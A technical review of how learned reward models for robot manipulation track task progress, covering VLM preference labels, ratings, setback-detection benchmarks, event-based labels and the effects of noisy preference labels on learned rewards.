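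A learned reward can correlate strongly with progress and still fall often during a successful attempt. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten frames show a drawer opening steadily, and a reward model scores them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10 and 9. The model orders 40 of the 45 pairs of frames correctly, an accuracy of 89%, and its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with true progress. Yet the score falls at five of the nine steps and peaks one frame before the end.

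Spikes can also arise because labels on longer pieces of behaviour don't specify which steps earned the reward, so a model may concentrate it on a few. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a penalty on sudden changes in reward between adjacent steps, which produced more even rewards and better policies. This ambiguity does not arise in RL-VLM-F, where each label compares two single images. A smoothness penalty could also discourage the sharp fall that a reward should show when a robot drops a cup.

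Policies can learn from a noisy reward because a brief dip lowers the total reward only slightly. The agent receives the score of its current state at every step, so a dip affects its reward only while the agent is passing through it. Suppose the agent can stay in a state that scores 0.5 per step, or pass through a state that scores 0.4 for one step and then stay in one that scores 0.6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 50 for staying and 59.8 for crossing the dip. The agent still has to cross the dip by chance during training before it can learn that crossing gives a higher return, and narrow dips are easier to cross than wide ones.

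### Why the VLM's labels beat the benchmark's own reward in Sweep Into

Wang and colleagues suspect that the unnecessary grasping term in MetaWorld's reward function misleads the agent in Sweep Into. A program comparing two states with this function may rank a cube in the gripper above a free cube that is closer to the hole. The VLM's instruction was only "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". The experiment counted a policy as successful when the cube ended up in the hole, so training on labels that favour grasping could produce the wrong behaviour.

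This explanation is plausible but untested. One direct test would be to remove the grasping term from the function, relabel the pairs and train again. The transparent arm may also have contributed. If the reward model in this comparison received the same images without the arm, those images did not show whether the gripper was holding the cube, so labels that depended on the grasp would have appeared random.

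The instruction to the VLM also matches the measure of progress almost word for word, so a mismatch in goals probably doesn't explain the misplaced peak in Sweep Into. Labelling errors or a poor fit by the network seem more likely.

### Human and scripted labels

Earlier evidence from human labels is less direct. Christiano and colleagues published learning curves that show how much true reward the policies earned over training, but not how the learned reward changed during a single attempt. A rising curve means that the learned reward was useful, but many differently shaped rewards could have produced the same curve.

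Some of their results still suggest that human labels can reflect progress better than the official reward does. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely passes other cars, so it gets little guidance from the official reward. The human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained on the official reward. In Ant, a simulated walking task, Christiano and colleagues asked the labellers to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". Policies trained on these labels did significantly better than those trained on labels from a program that compared official rewards. The official reward also included a bonus for staying upright but, as in Sweep Into, it was not the best source of labels.

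Human labels did not always help. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on them never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

### Similarity scores without preference labels

CLIP-style rewards involve no comparisons, but they are the usual baseline in this literature. CLIP turns an image and a sentence into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

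reward = (image vector · sentence vector) / (length of image vector × length of sentence vector).

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, plotted this reward for two simple control tasks. They computed it at different values of one number that describes the state, rather than over the course of an expert's attempt. In CartPole, they varied the angle of the pole. The reward was highest when the pole was upright and had a good shape around that point. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill, they varied the car's horizontal position. The reward peaked in roughly the right place, but its shape elsewhere was poor, and they could not train a successful agent on it.

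They suspected that the plain line drawing of the hill looked too little like the photographs CLIP was trained on. To test this, they gave the hill and the car realistic textures. They also added a second sentence describing the scene without the goal, and used it to remove part of the image vector unrelated to the difference between the two sentences. With both changes, the reward followed the slope of the hill more closely, and agents succeeded in every attempt for most strengths of the second change.

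Similarity scores look worse in robot manipulation. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) plotted an image-text model's similarity score along an optimal attempt at opening a door. The score partly tracked progress but was noisy and poorly aligned with it. The size of the disadvantage is uncertain, however. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found CLIP rewards noisy in MetaWorld, but the policies it trained on CLIP and RoboCLIP rewards did better than Wang and colleagues had reported.

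### Ratings instead of comparisons

Luu and colleagues trained their own reward model, ERL-VLM, on ratings. A VLM sees one image or short segment at a time and rates it, for example as bad, average or good. To connect rewards to ratings, the method adds up the learned rewards in a segment and rescales the sum within each training batch to a number R between 0 and 1. Boundaries b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on divide this range into rating classes. The predicted probability of class i is proportional to

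exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)).

The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the class with those boundaries gets the highest probability. The boundaries shift so that each class contains as many segments as the VLM gave that rating. Luu and colleagues also included every rating level in each batch and replaced cross-entropy with an absolute-error loss, which is less sensitive to wrong ratings.

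Luu and colleagues then compared ERL-VLM, RL-VLM-F and CLIP along expert attempts at the same three MetaWorld tasks, with the same measures of progress. The rewards learned by ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F both rose as the attempts advanced, but ERL-VLM's followed progress more closely and was significantly less noisy. The curves don't show whether the ratings caused this difference, because ERL-VLM also differs from RL-VLM-F in its loss, batches and prompts. When they trained RL-VLM-F with the absolute-error loss, performance improved only slightly, so the loss alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the policies.

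The smoother reward did not always produce a better policy. On the drawer task, RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM performed about equally well, which is further evidence that a policy can tolerate a lot of noise. On Soccer, RL-VLM-F did worse in this rerun than in the original study. The rerun used a newer model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, and half as many queries, so the lower result could come from having fewer queries or from something else.

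Luu and colleagues also plotted rewards for four tasks in ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the mug in the coffee maker". ERL-VLM again gave smoother and more consistent rewards than the other methods. But ALFRED has no measure of true progress, so these plots can't show whether the smoother rewards were more accurate.

The ratings contain little information about gradual progress. In one successful attempt to fetch the mug, the VLM rated the first ten steps bad, the eleventh average and the twelfth good. The third and ninth steps got the same rating, although the agent was much closer to the mug by the ninth. If the reward rises during the approach, the rise must come from how the network generalises between similar views or from ratings of other attempts.

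### Adapting the VLM to the task

Ghosh and colleagues combined VLM labels with human ones in a method called PrefVLM. An image-text model first labels pairs of 50-step segments by adding up its similarity scores for each segment's frames. The method then checks each label against the current reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction, reverses those that strongly contradict it, and sends a sample of the uncertain pairs to people for labeling. The human labels also train two small layers added to the image-text model. These layers have a second training task, which is to predict which action led from one image to the next.

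Across five MetaWorld tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE, an established preference-based method, with 2,000. Labels from the similarity scores alone did not produce successful policies, whereas labels from Gemini-Pro alone did in Wang and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in other ways, but an image-text model that outputs only a similarity score probably gives much less reliable labels than a VLM that can describe and compare two images.

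Ghosh and colleagues plotted the similarity score before and after adaptation for opening a door and closing a drawer. After adaptation, the score followed task progress better, reached higher values near the end and no longer dropped abruptly. However, the plots show the model that produces the labels, while the policy trains on a separate reward model fitted to those labels. Each curve is also an average over five expert attempts, so the score along any single attempt could be considerably rougher. If the errors in these attempts were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The two curves can still be compared fairly because both average the same attempts.

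### Which states the curves leave out

Together, the plots from Wang, Luu and Ghosh and their colleagues compare a score with measured progress in only five tasks, all in MetaWorld and about moving a single object. Wang and colleagues did not plot rewards for the cloth, rope or water tasks, where progress is harder to reduce to one distance. A plot for the cloth task would have been especially informative, since that was the only task where the VLM's labels produced a worse policy than the benchmark's.

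All of these curves also follow successful attempts. The drawer never slides shut and the ball never rolls away from the goal, so these plots, like VOC, cannot distinguish a score that tracks progress from one that only counts time.

The expert's states were probably familiar to the reward models too. RL-VLM-F keeps collecting labels as the policy improves, and its policies learned all three plotted tasks, so by the end of training the stored images would have included many of a drawer opening or a cube nearing the hole. A curve through such states is weak evidence of how the reward behaves on states unlike its training data.

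When Ghosh and colleagues trained PrefVLM without the action-prediction exercise, the policy's success rate rose at first and then declined. They attribute the decline to the human labels, which compared clips from an early, poor policy and became a worse guide as the policy changed. Performance remained stable when they included the exercise.

Plotting the reward against the state, as Rocamonde and colleagues did, would cover positions that no expert visits. Such a plot is easy to make when a single angle or position describes how close the agent is to the goal. A MetaWorld state has 39 numbers, so an experimenter could vary only a few at a time, such as the drawer's position and the distance between the gripper and the handle.

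## Does it fall when progress stalls or is lost?

Successful demonstrations cannot show whether a reward falls after a setback, because time and progress move together in them.

Many robot reward models are trained on time labels, which give frame t of a demonstration with T frames the target t/T. These targets are roughly right while the task advances steadily. But if the robot drops a cup halfway through, the frame after the drop gets a higher target than the frame before it. Some methods play demonstrations backwards to create examples of falling progress. Liang and colleagues point out that reversed videos are a poor substitute for real drops, which unfold forwards in time.

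### A benchmark with real setbacks

Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, uses videos from RoboChallenge, a platform where learned policies attempt standardised tasks with real robots. The 1,117 videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. The policies dropped things, put them in the wrong place and tried again without anyone staging the failures.

For each task, Liang and colleagues listed the conditions that earn credit, such as an object resting in a certain place. Annotators then went through every attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot met, lost or regained a condition. A program turned these marks into a score over time, which serves as the label. In one attempt at putting books back, the robot swept a shelved book and the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds, and the label dropped to zero. A second score, which adds up completed actions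 and never decreases, was 0.25 at the end of that attempt.

Even recordings full of failures contain few informative setbacks, so Liang and colleagues collected the hard cases in four suites.

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The robot wipes the table but the stain remains | Score the attempt below one that removes the stain |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
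| Persistence/Reversal | The robot knocks over the shelf it has just filled | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
| Visibility | The camera does not show the object going into the drawer | Abstain or report more uncertainty |

### How many falls the evaluators detect

To test the 27 evaluators, Liang and colleagues took one frame per second and checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the label. The label changed at 17,381 of these steps and fell at 1,702 of them. The same fall can appear in videos from several cameras, so there were fewer than 1,702 separate falls. An unchanged score counted as a miss.

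Recall on falls is the share of real falls at which the evaluator's score also fell. Precision is the share of the evaluator's falls that were real. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best F1 on falls in the main comparison was 0.366, from GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI. The model received all the frames in order and scored each from 0 to 100, a setup Liang and colleagues call Sequence style. For every 100 real falls, it caught about 24 and raised 9 false alarms. In Pair style, it saw only two consecutive frames and had to choose whether the later one was closer to or further from completion. It then caught about 36 falls in 100 but raised 73 false alarms, for a similar F1 of 0.340.

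Pair style resembles the labelling in RL-VLM-F, but did not let the VLM decline to answer. The results suggest that VLM labels for neighbouring frames would be unreliable where a setback occurs.

| Evaluator | What it learned from | F1 on rises | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Sequence style | General training, then a prompt | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.898 |
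| GPT-6.1 Sol, Pair style | General training, then a prompt | 0.925 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | – |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | Progress labels on video with failures and recoveries | 0.919 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 | 0.695 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | Grades from people, recorded successes and VLMs | 0.829 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 0.915 |
| Robometer-4B | Time labels, success labels and preferences | 0.893 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.832 |
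| RoboReward-4B | Grades for whole attempts | 0.410 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.807 |
| Clock (always rises) | Nothing | 0.949 | – | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Clock running backwards (always falls) | Nothing | 0 | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.178 | −1.000 |

The two clocks ignore the video. Because 90.2% of the changes are rises, the ordinary clock has a higher F1 on rises than any evaluator in the table. Its average F1 across rises and falls is 0.474, higher than 9 of the 18 specialised evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested with a single camera. Their study doesn't include the backwards clock, but its scores can be calculated from the same counts. It catches every fall, and although about 90% of its alarms are false, its F1 on falls is still 0.178. Robometer scores only slightly higher, at 0.214, and RoboReward scores much lower, at 0.072.

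RoboReward fails because its score hardly changes, staying the same at 73% of the steps. The scores of most other specialised evaluators fluctuate too much, and the median evaluator's score fell at a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing. The scores of the VLMs in Sequence style fell too rarely, at only 1.9% to 3.9% of steps, so they missed most of the real losses of progress.

Robometer's score rose at 74% of the steps where the task went backwards. A policy trained with the change in this score as its reward would often get a positive reward for losing progress.

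This is only indirect evidence about reward models learned from preferences. Robometer was trained partly on preferences, but none of the 27 evaluators is a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a single task, such as RL-VLM-F's reward model.

### Which falls they miss

In about half of the falls (863 of 1,702), the label fell because an attempted action failed. For example, the labelling program gives temporary credit while the robot is trying to grasp an object and withdraws it if the grasp fails. An evaluator that gives no credit for trying would miss both the rise and the fall, although its judgment is arguably better. The low recall figures therefore somewhat overstate the problem.

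Missing the other falls is harder to excuse. In 704 of them, the robot dropped something or failed to release it properly. The VLMs in Sequence style caught between 12% and 39% of these, far above their overall rate of reporting falls, so they do respond to dropped objects. They caught at most 6% of the 54 falls that followed a placement in the wrong location. Liang and colleagues explain that dropping an object looks like a setback, whereas putting it in the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's VLM, rose to full progress.

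Robometer did better on conditions that the robot had achieved and then lost. It detected 55% of these falls, 40 percentage points above its overall rate of reporting falls. VLAC-Cut detected 15%, despite having the best F1 of the specialised evaluators with one camera, and RoboReward detected none. But all 66 of these falls come from seven attempts, so a few scenes could have determined this ranking.

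The camera view causes part of the difficulty. The label describes what happened, even if the video being scored doesn't show it, and about a third of the videos show only part of the evidence. When Liang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol all three synchronised camera views of 205 clips in Pair style, its F1 on falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. That is a large gain from a simple change, but many falls still go undetected.

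When the view showed nothing of the task, six of the seven VLMs in Pair style still reported a rise at 55% to 99% of steps. The forced choice meant they had to answer, but it doesn't explain why they answered "rising" more often than not. They probably default to the usual direction of progress when they have no evidence.

### Stalls

The F1 scores don't cover stalls, because Liang and colleagues scored only the steps where the label changed. A reward can therefore rise slowly while the robot makes no progress without lowering its F1 score. Pair style also doesn't include an "unchanged" answer.

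A separate, more direct analysis covers 922 steps where the count of completed actions rose but the task state did not advance. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, all in Pair style, reported a rise 9 to 10 percentage points more often at these steps than at steps where neither the count nor the state changed. Their scores seem to partly reflect the action itself. VLAC-Cut and Flora-Rewarder showed no such difference, but mainly because they reported rises often at all steps. For instance, VLAC-Cut's score rose at 72% of the steps where the task went backwards.

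For example, in one video a robot went through the motion of watering a plant without watering it. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine evaluators gave this video, and six of the nine scores stayed the same or rose after the motion.

### Finished attempts are easier

The same evaluators are much better at comparing finished attempts. Liang and colleagues looked at 28 tasks in which some attempts ended closer to completion than others. The attempt whose final state GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest was the most complete in 85% of these tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. When they ranked all attempts by Robometer's final scores, every attempt in the top tenth was fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection.

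This task is probably easier because final states often differ a lot and a single frame can show the difference, whereas two frames one second apart may differ only in whether a gripper is still holding a cup.

An evaluator can also detect falls relatively well but judge finished attempts badly. VLAC-Cut gave half of the 34 failed attempts in the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites a final score as high as a typical completed attempt's. Robometer did this for 9%.

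VOC, the correlation between scores and frame order, is a poor guide to which evaluators detect falls. Across the 18 specialised evaluators, VOC's rank correlation with F1 on falls was 0.38. In 52 of the 153 pairs, about a third, the evaluator with the higher VOC had the lower F1. The correlation was 0.71 among the general-purpose VLMs, but there were only seven of them.

Liang and colleagues also examined 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these attempts. The median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for any evaluator, so this is weaker evidence than the cases where the score failed to fall.

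### Why a comparison of whole attempts does not locate a setback

Preferences seem to fix the faults of time labels, which is the argument for Robometer, a 2026 reward model that *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests. Robometer learns per-frame progress from time labels on expert demonstrations, where those labels are roughly valid. It is hard to say whether a particular moment of a failed attempt deserves 30% or 50%, but easy to say that the attempt was worse than a successful one. Comparing trajectories lets a model learn from failures that time labels would describe wrongly. It also scales well. Robometer's dataset contains more than a million trajectories, including failed and clumsy ones, from 21 robot platforms.

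Nie and colleagues object that such a preference label describes the overall quality of an attempt, while training a policy requires information about when progress changed and in which direction. An attempt can fail while keeping much of its progress, or succeed after losing some and recovering it.

Suppose a robot makes two attempts at lifting a cup, and both begin with the same four frames, in which it lifts the cup and then drops it. In attempt A, the robot picks up the cup again and finishes. In attempt B, the cup rolls off the table. A reward model gives the four shared frames 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. It gives A's last two frames 0.6 and 1.0, and B's last two frames 0 and 0. The rewards sum to 2.7 for A and 1.1 for B, a gap of 1.6, so the predicted probability of preferring A under the Bradley–Terry formula is 0.83.

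If the score for the dropped cup changes from 0.2 to 0.9, the reward rises when the cup falls. Both sums go up by 0.7, so the gap between them, the probability and the loss stay the same. Training on this comparison therefore doesn't favour either score.

If only the losing attempt contains a drop, the label carries some information about drops, and over many comparisons the model can learn that dropped cups are more common in losing attempts. Recoveries weaken this signal because they mean that some winning attempts include dropped cups too. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories cannot rule out a reward that moves the wrong way at a single step.

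RoboValue, another 2026 benchmark, contains attempts built much like A and B. Liang and colleagues describe planted failures from which the robot either recovers or doesn't, across 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. A reward model can rank these attempts correctly just by judging their endings well. Testing the score at the moment of failure would show whether it fell.

### Comparing moments within one attempt

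Nie and colleagues propose to label the setback itself. Their reward model, Event2Reward, still learns its scale from time labels on clean successes. For other attempts, annotators mark an event and a reference frame before it, plus a recovery frame if the robot makes up the loss. Each event says how the scores p for two moments of the same attempt should relate:

- During a stall, p should stay within 0.02 of the reference.
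- If the attempt makes no further progress, p should not exceed the reference.
- After a loss that the robot never makes up, p should be at least 0.1 below the reference.
- Between a loss and a recovery, p should be below both the reference and the recovery frame, usually by at least 0.1.

The loss for a drop with a later recovery is

loss = max(0, p − min(reference, recovery) + 0.1)².

If the model scores the frame before the drop at 0.60, the dropped cup at 0.62 and the recovered cup at 0.65, the loss is (0.62 − 0.60 + 0.1)² = 0.0144. Training pushes the dropped cup's score down until it reaches 0.50, and below that the loss is zero. The gradient doesn't pass through the reference scores, so the model cannot reduce this loss by raising them. These annotations amount to preferences between two moments, though the loss isn't the Bradley–Terry loss.

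The policy then receives the task reward plus γp(next) − p(now), which is potential-based shaping with the progress score p as the potential. With γ = 0.998, dropping the cup reduces the policy's reward by about 0.15 if the score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, but adds about 0.02 if the score rises to 0.62.

### The direct test of preferences

To find out which labels help, Nie and colleagues took a reward model trained on time labels from 2,000 clean successes in LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and continued training several copies of it, each with different labels. The preference and event variants drew on the same additional pool of 1,720 failures and 839 successes with stalls or setbacks. A program produced the preferences by pairing a success with a failure at the same task and marking the success as better.

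They then trained policies on four of the tasks with each reward, using five random seeds. The learning score in the table is the policy's average success rate over all of training, so both faster learning and a better final policy raise it. For 46 attempts in which the robot permanently lost progress, the last column gives the share of frames after the loss that the model scored below the frame before it.

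| Labels in continued training | Learning score (± standard deviation) | Success at last test | Frames after a loss scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% ± 10.1 | 46.1% | 41.6% |
| Time labels and whole-attempt preferences | 19.4% ± 14.3 | 46.9% | 48.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons within attempts | 36.7% ± 7.8 | 74.7% | 54.5% |
| Same data as the previous row, comparison loss switched off | 19.1% ± 7.6 | 53.0% | 44.9% |

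Adding preferences did not change the learning score, but adding comparisons within attempts nearly doubled it. The control with the loss switched off rules out the changed mix of training data as the cause of the increase. The time labels are still needed, because a variant that continued training on within-attempt comparisons alone produced nearly constant scores and the worst policies.

On pairs of attempts held back from training, the preference variant picked the successful one 95% of the time, averaged over ten tasks. It is another model that ranks attempts accurately but doesn't help a policy much.

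But this is a narrow test of preferences, because the preference labels trained a separate output of the network, while the policy's reward came from the progress output. Preferences could influence that reward only through the layers that the two outputs share. Nie and colleagues did not test an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in which the preference loss acts directly on the scores that the policy receives. The argument about cups A and B also applies to such a model, but the disadvantage could be larger or smaller.

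The preferences also compared complete attempts, whereas Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds, which can show a drop and little else. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against comparing complete attempts than against using preferences in general.

The experiment also used five seeds per condition, with standard deviations of 10 and 14 points, so it could have missed a 10-point benefit or harm from preferences. Within-attempt comparisons beat preferences by 17 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Nie and colleagues trained only one reward model per condition, so the spread between seeds measures how much the policies vary, but not how much a second reward model would have differed.

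Even the best combination gave lower scores to frames after a permanent loss only 54.5% of the time. The policies improved much more than this measure did. The labels for stalls and for attempts without further progress may explain much of that improvement, because a policy probably spends more time stuck than losing progress. This is a guess, since the experiment doesn't separate the types of event.

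### Policies trained with Event2Reward

The full version of Event2Reward uses far more data, including event labels on attempts from about 100,000 raw recordings of real robots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed events, human annotators labeled the same attempts independently, and reviewers settled disagreements. On a subset of 8,146 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time.

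Nie and colleagues compared policies on 40 simulated tasks in four LIBERO suites. They adapted Event2Reward and Robometer to each suite with the same 200 attempts. The table shows average success at the end of training.

| LIBERO suite | Task reward only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
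| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |

On the Goal suite, policies trained with Robometer's shaping reward did 10 points worse than policies trained without shaping, a gap larger than the spread between seeds. In theory, potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a misleading score would mainly slow learning. Training was limited to 200,000 steps, so slower learning would result in a worse final policy.

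On real robots, policies trained for 30 minutes with Event2Reward succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for the task reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the success rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, respectively. For each task, a person spent about one minute annotating events in five clumsy attempts.

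These comparisons don't isolate the effect of labelling setbacks, because the two reward models also differ in their underlying VLM and earlier training. When Nie and colleagues skipped the training stage that uses the large event-labelled dataset, success on the Object suite dropped only from 72.2% to 70.1%, still well above Robometer. Both versions learned from events during the final adaptation, so a small number of labelled setbacks from the target task may be enough. The four-task experiment is better evidence that the event labels themselves help.

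### How far should the score fall?

Marking a setback shows when progress fell but not by how much. Event2Reward uses a minimum drop of 0.1, however much progress the robot lost. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, need an exact progress value for every frame because their model learns a full progress curve. They recorded 3,156 attempts at handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, all of which eventually succeeded, and marked the frames in which the robot made an error, such as closing its gripper on nothing.

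Their rule makes progress fall during an error as fast as it had been rising before, without going below zero. If progress had been rising by 0.01 per frame and stood at 0.40, an error lasting 20 frames would lower it to 0.20, and one lasting 40 frames would lower it to 0. After the error, the target rises in a straight line towards the end of the stage. The rule thus again measures progress by time, so the size of the fall depends on how long the error lasted, not on whether the robot dropped a bottle or merely missed it.

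The resulting model, REMORA, had a lower average error than SARM, an earlier progress model that learns from annotated task stages. But an average over all frames is weak evidence about setbacks. The parcel recordings contain only 461 error frames, compared with 584,348 frames with stage labels, so a model could miss every error with little effect on its average error. The bottle recordings are more useful because they contain 22,002 error frames, but that is still only about 3% of the number with stage labels.

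The way REMORA smooths its scores can also delay a fall. It predicts a probability for each level of progress. When the images are ambiguous, this distribution may have several peaks, and REMORA selects the one nearest its previous estimate. This prevents the score from jumping back and forth between two similar-looking stages. But if the estimate is 0.8 when the robot drops the bottle, and the new prediction has a large peak at 0.2 and a small one at 0.8, the estimate stays at 0.8 for as long as the small peak qualifies as a candidate.

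Some scores should not always fall when progress is lost. Liang and colleagues note that a model of expected return estimates what the robot will still achieve, so its score can rightly stay high after a drop if the policy is likely to recover. Even when accurate, such a score may be useless for detecting that the cup is back on the table.

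## What do wrong preference labels do to the learned reward?

Preference labels can be wrong, just as time labels are after every setback. People misjudge clips, and a VLM may have to guess when two images look alike. The effect on the learned reward depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. Random errors mostly shrink the differences between rewards, while errors that consistently favour the same wrong item can reverse them.

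### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, separated several kinds of error by writing programs that imitate imperfect labellers. The programs know the true reward, so the experimenters control the errors and can measure how well the resulting policies do. They modify the Bradley–Terry formula as follows:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B)))), where S(A) = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ.

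Here rₜ is the true reward at step t of a segment with H steps. β sets how reliably the labeller chooses the higher sum. At β = 0 every choice is random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect accuracy. Unlike the policy's discount factor, γ here shrinks the weight of earlier steps, to imitate a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended.

| Labeller | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the segment with more true reward |
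| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the formula, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Chooses like Oracle, but a random 10% of the labels are flipped |
| Myopic | Always chooses the higher sum, but with γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no label if both segments earn less than a threshold |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the segments' rewards differ by less than a threshold |

Stoc and Mistake both make random errors, but Stoc makes more of them when the two segments' reward sums are close. It picks the wrong segment 27% of the time if the sums differ by 1 and 0.7% of the time if they differ by 5. Mistake picks the wrong segment 10% of the time, however much the sums differ.

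Myopic has no randomness, but it can still mislabel the same pair every time. Suppose a robot walks well for the first 30 steps of a 50-step segment, earning 1 per step, and then stands still. In another segment, it stands still for 40 steps and walks for the last 10. The true totals are 30 and 10, but the weighted sums are about 1.2 and 6.5, so Myopic always labels the second segment as better. This may be a reasonable way to judge task progress, because the end of a clip shows how far the robot has got, but it conflicts with a reward model that gives every step equal weight.

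Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two MetaWorld tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is their updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. When the labels were correct, both methods did fairly well, and the learned reward followed the true reward reasonably closely. Both often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake.

Skip and Equal pick a preferred segment less often than Oracle, but they never pick the wrong one. On Quadruped, a hard task in which a four-legged robot must walk, their labels even produced better policies than Oracle's. Equal's ties plausibly help because they train the reward model to predict similar rewards for segments that differ little. Oracle gives the same label whether two segments differ by 0.01 or by 100, so training pushes their predicted rewards apart in both cases.

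The poor results with Stoc are more surprising. Its errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so with unlimited labels they would help the reward model recover the sizes of reward differences. But the walking experiments used at most 2,000 labels, which is too few for the errors to average out.

### What random flips do to a reward gap

Suppose item A is always better than item B, and a share ε of the labels on this pair is flipped. If P is the model's predicted probability that A wins, the average loss is

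loss = −[(1 − ε) · ln P + ε · ln(1 − P)].

The slope of this loss with respect to the reward gap is P − (1 − ε), so the loss is lowest at P = 1 − ε. Inverting the logistic function gives the fitted gap:

gap = ln((1 − ε) / ε).

The gap is 2.20 if 10% of the labels are flipped, 0.85 at 30%, and 0 at 50%. It stays positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so A keeps the higher reward.

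The slope also shows why a few wrong labels have so much influence. If the model already predicts A with 95% confidence, the slope has size 0.05 for a correct label, which raises the gap, and 0.95 for a wrong label, which lowers it. One wrong label therefore cancels 19 correct ones.

Flipping preference labels at a constant rate shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones, which flattens the contrast between very good and very bad behaviour. When true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and 10% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 1.0 is learned as 0.78, a gap of 3.0 as 1.83, and no learned gap can exceed 2.20.

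The guarantee that flips don't reverse a pair's order holds only when labellers compare that pair many times. With three labels per pair, the majority label is wrong for 2.8% of pairs if 10% of labels are flipped, and for 21.6% if 30% are flipped. A large network can memorise these errors.

The order can also break when some pairs are missing from the data. Suppose the labels compare a drawer open 10 cm with a closed one, 20 cm with 10 cm, and 30 cm with a closed drawer. For each pair, 90% of the labels rank the wider opening higher and 10% are flipped, so the fitted rewards in each pair differ by 2.2. If the closed drawer scores 0, then 10 cm scores 2.2, 20 cm scores 4.4, and 30 cm scores 2.2. The reward falls between 20 cm and 30 cm, although no label ranks 20 cm above 30 cm. Even with one direct comparison of 30 cm and 20 cm for every ten of each other pair, 30 cm would score about 0.5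 lower than 20 cm. Comparing all the positions equally often would restore the right order. Real networks give similar scores to similar states, which may weaken this effect.

Systematic labelling errors can reverse the learned order even when the data has no gaps. If a labeller prefers the wrong item in 80% of comparisons, perhaps because it is better lit, the fitted reward for the correct item is 1.39 lower than for the wrong one. Collecting more labels from the same labeller only makes this wrong estimate more precise.

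Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels, by replacing each label of 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. They found only marginal gains with the Mistake labeller. Smoothing stops the model from becoming overconfident about single labels, but it also compresses the reward further, which may explain the small gains. With 10% flips, it lowers the winning share from 90% to 86%, which shrinks the fitted gap from 2.20 to 1.82. Building the errors into the model's prediction widens the gap instead. If the model assumes that a tenth of all answers are coin tosses, a winning share of 90% implies a gap of 2.83.

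### Noisy labels can leave test accuracy high

Policies became much worse when Tien and colleagues added errors to the labels, although shrunken gaps alone would not necessarily harm a policy. They used the modified formula from B-Pref to create four kinds of imperfect label for whole trajectories: random choice with β = 1, 10% flips, mild short-sightedness with γ = 0.99, and skipped pairs.

Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high throughout. It was at least as high with random choice and with skipped pairs as with perfect labels, although the policies were far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

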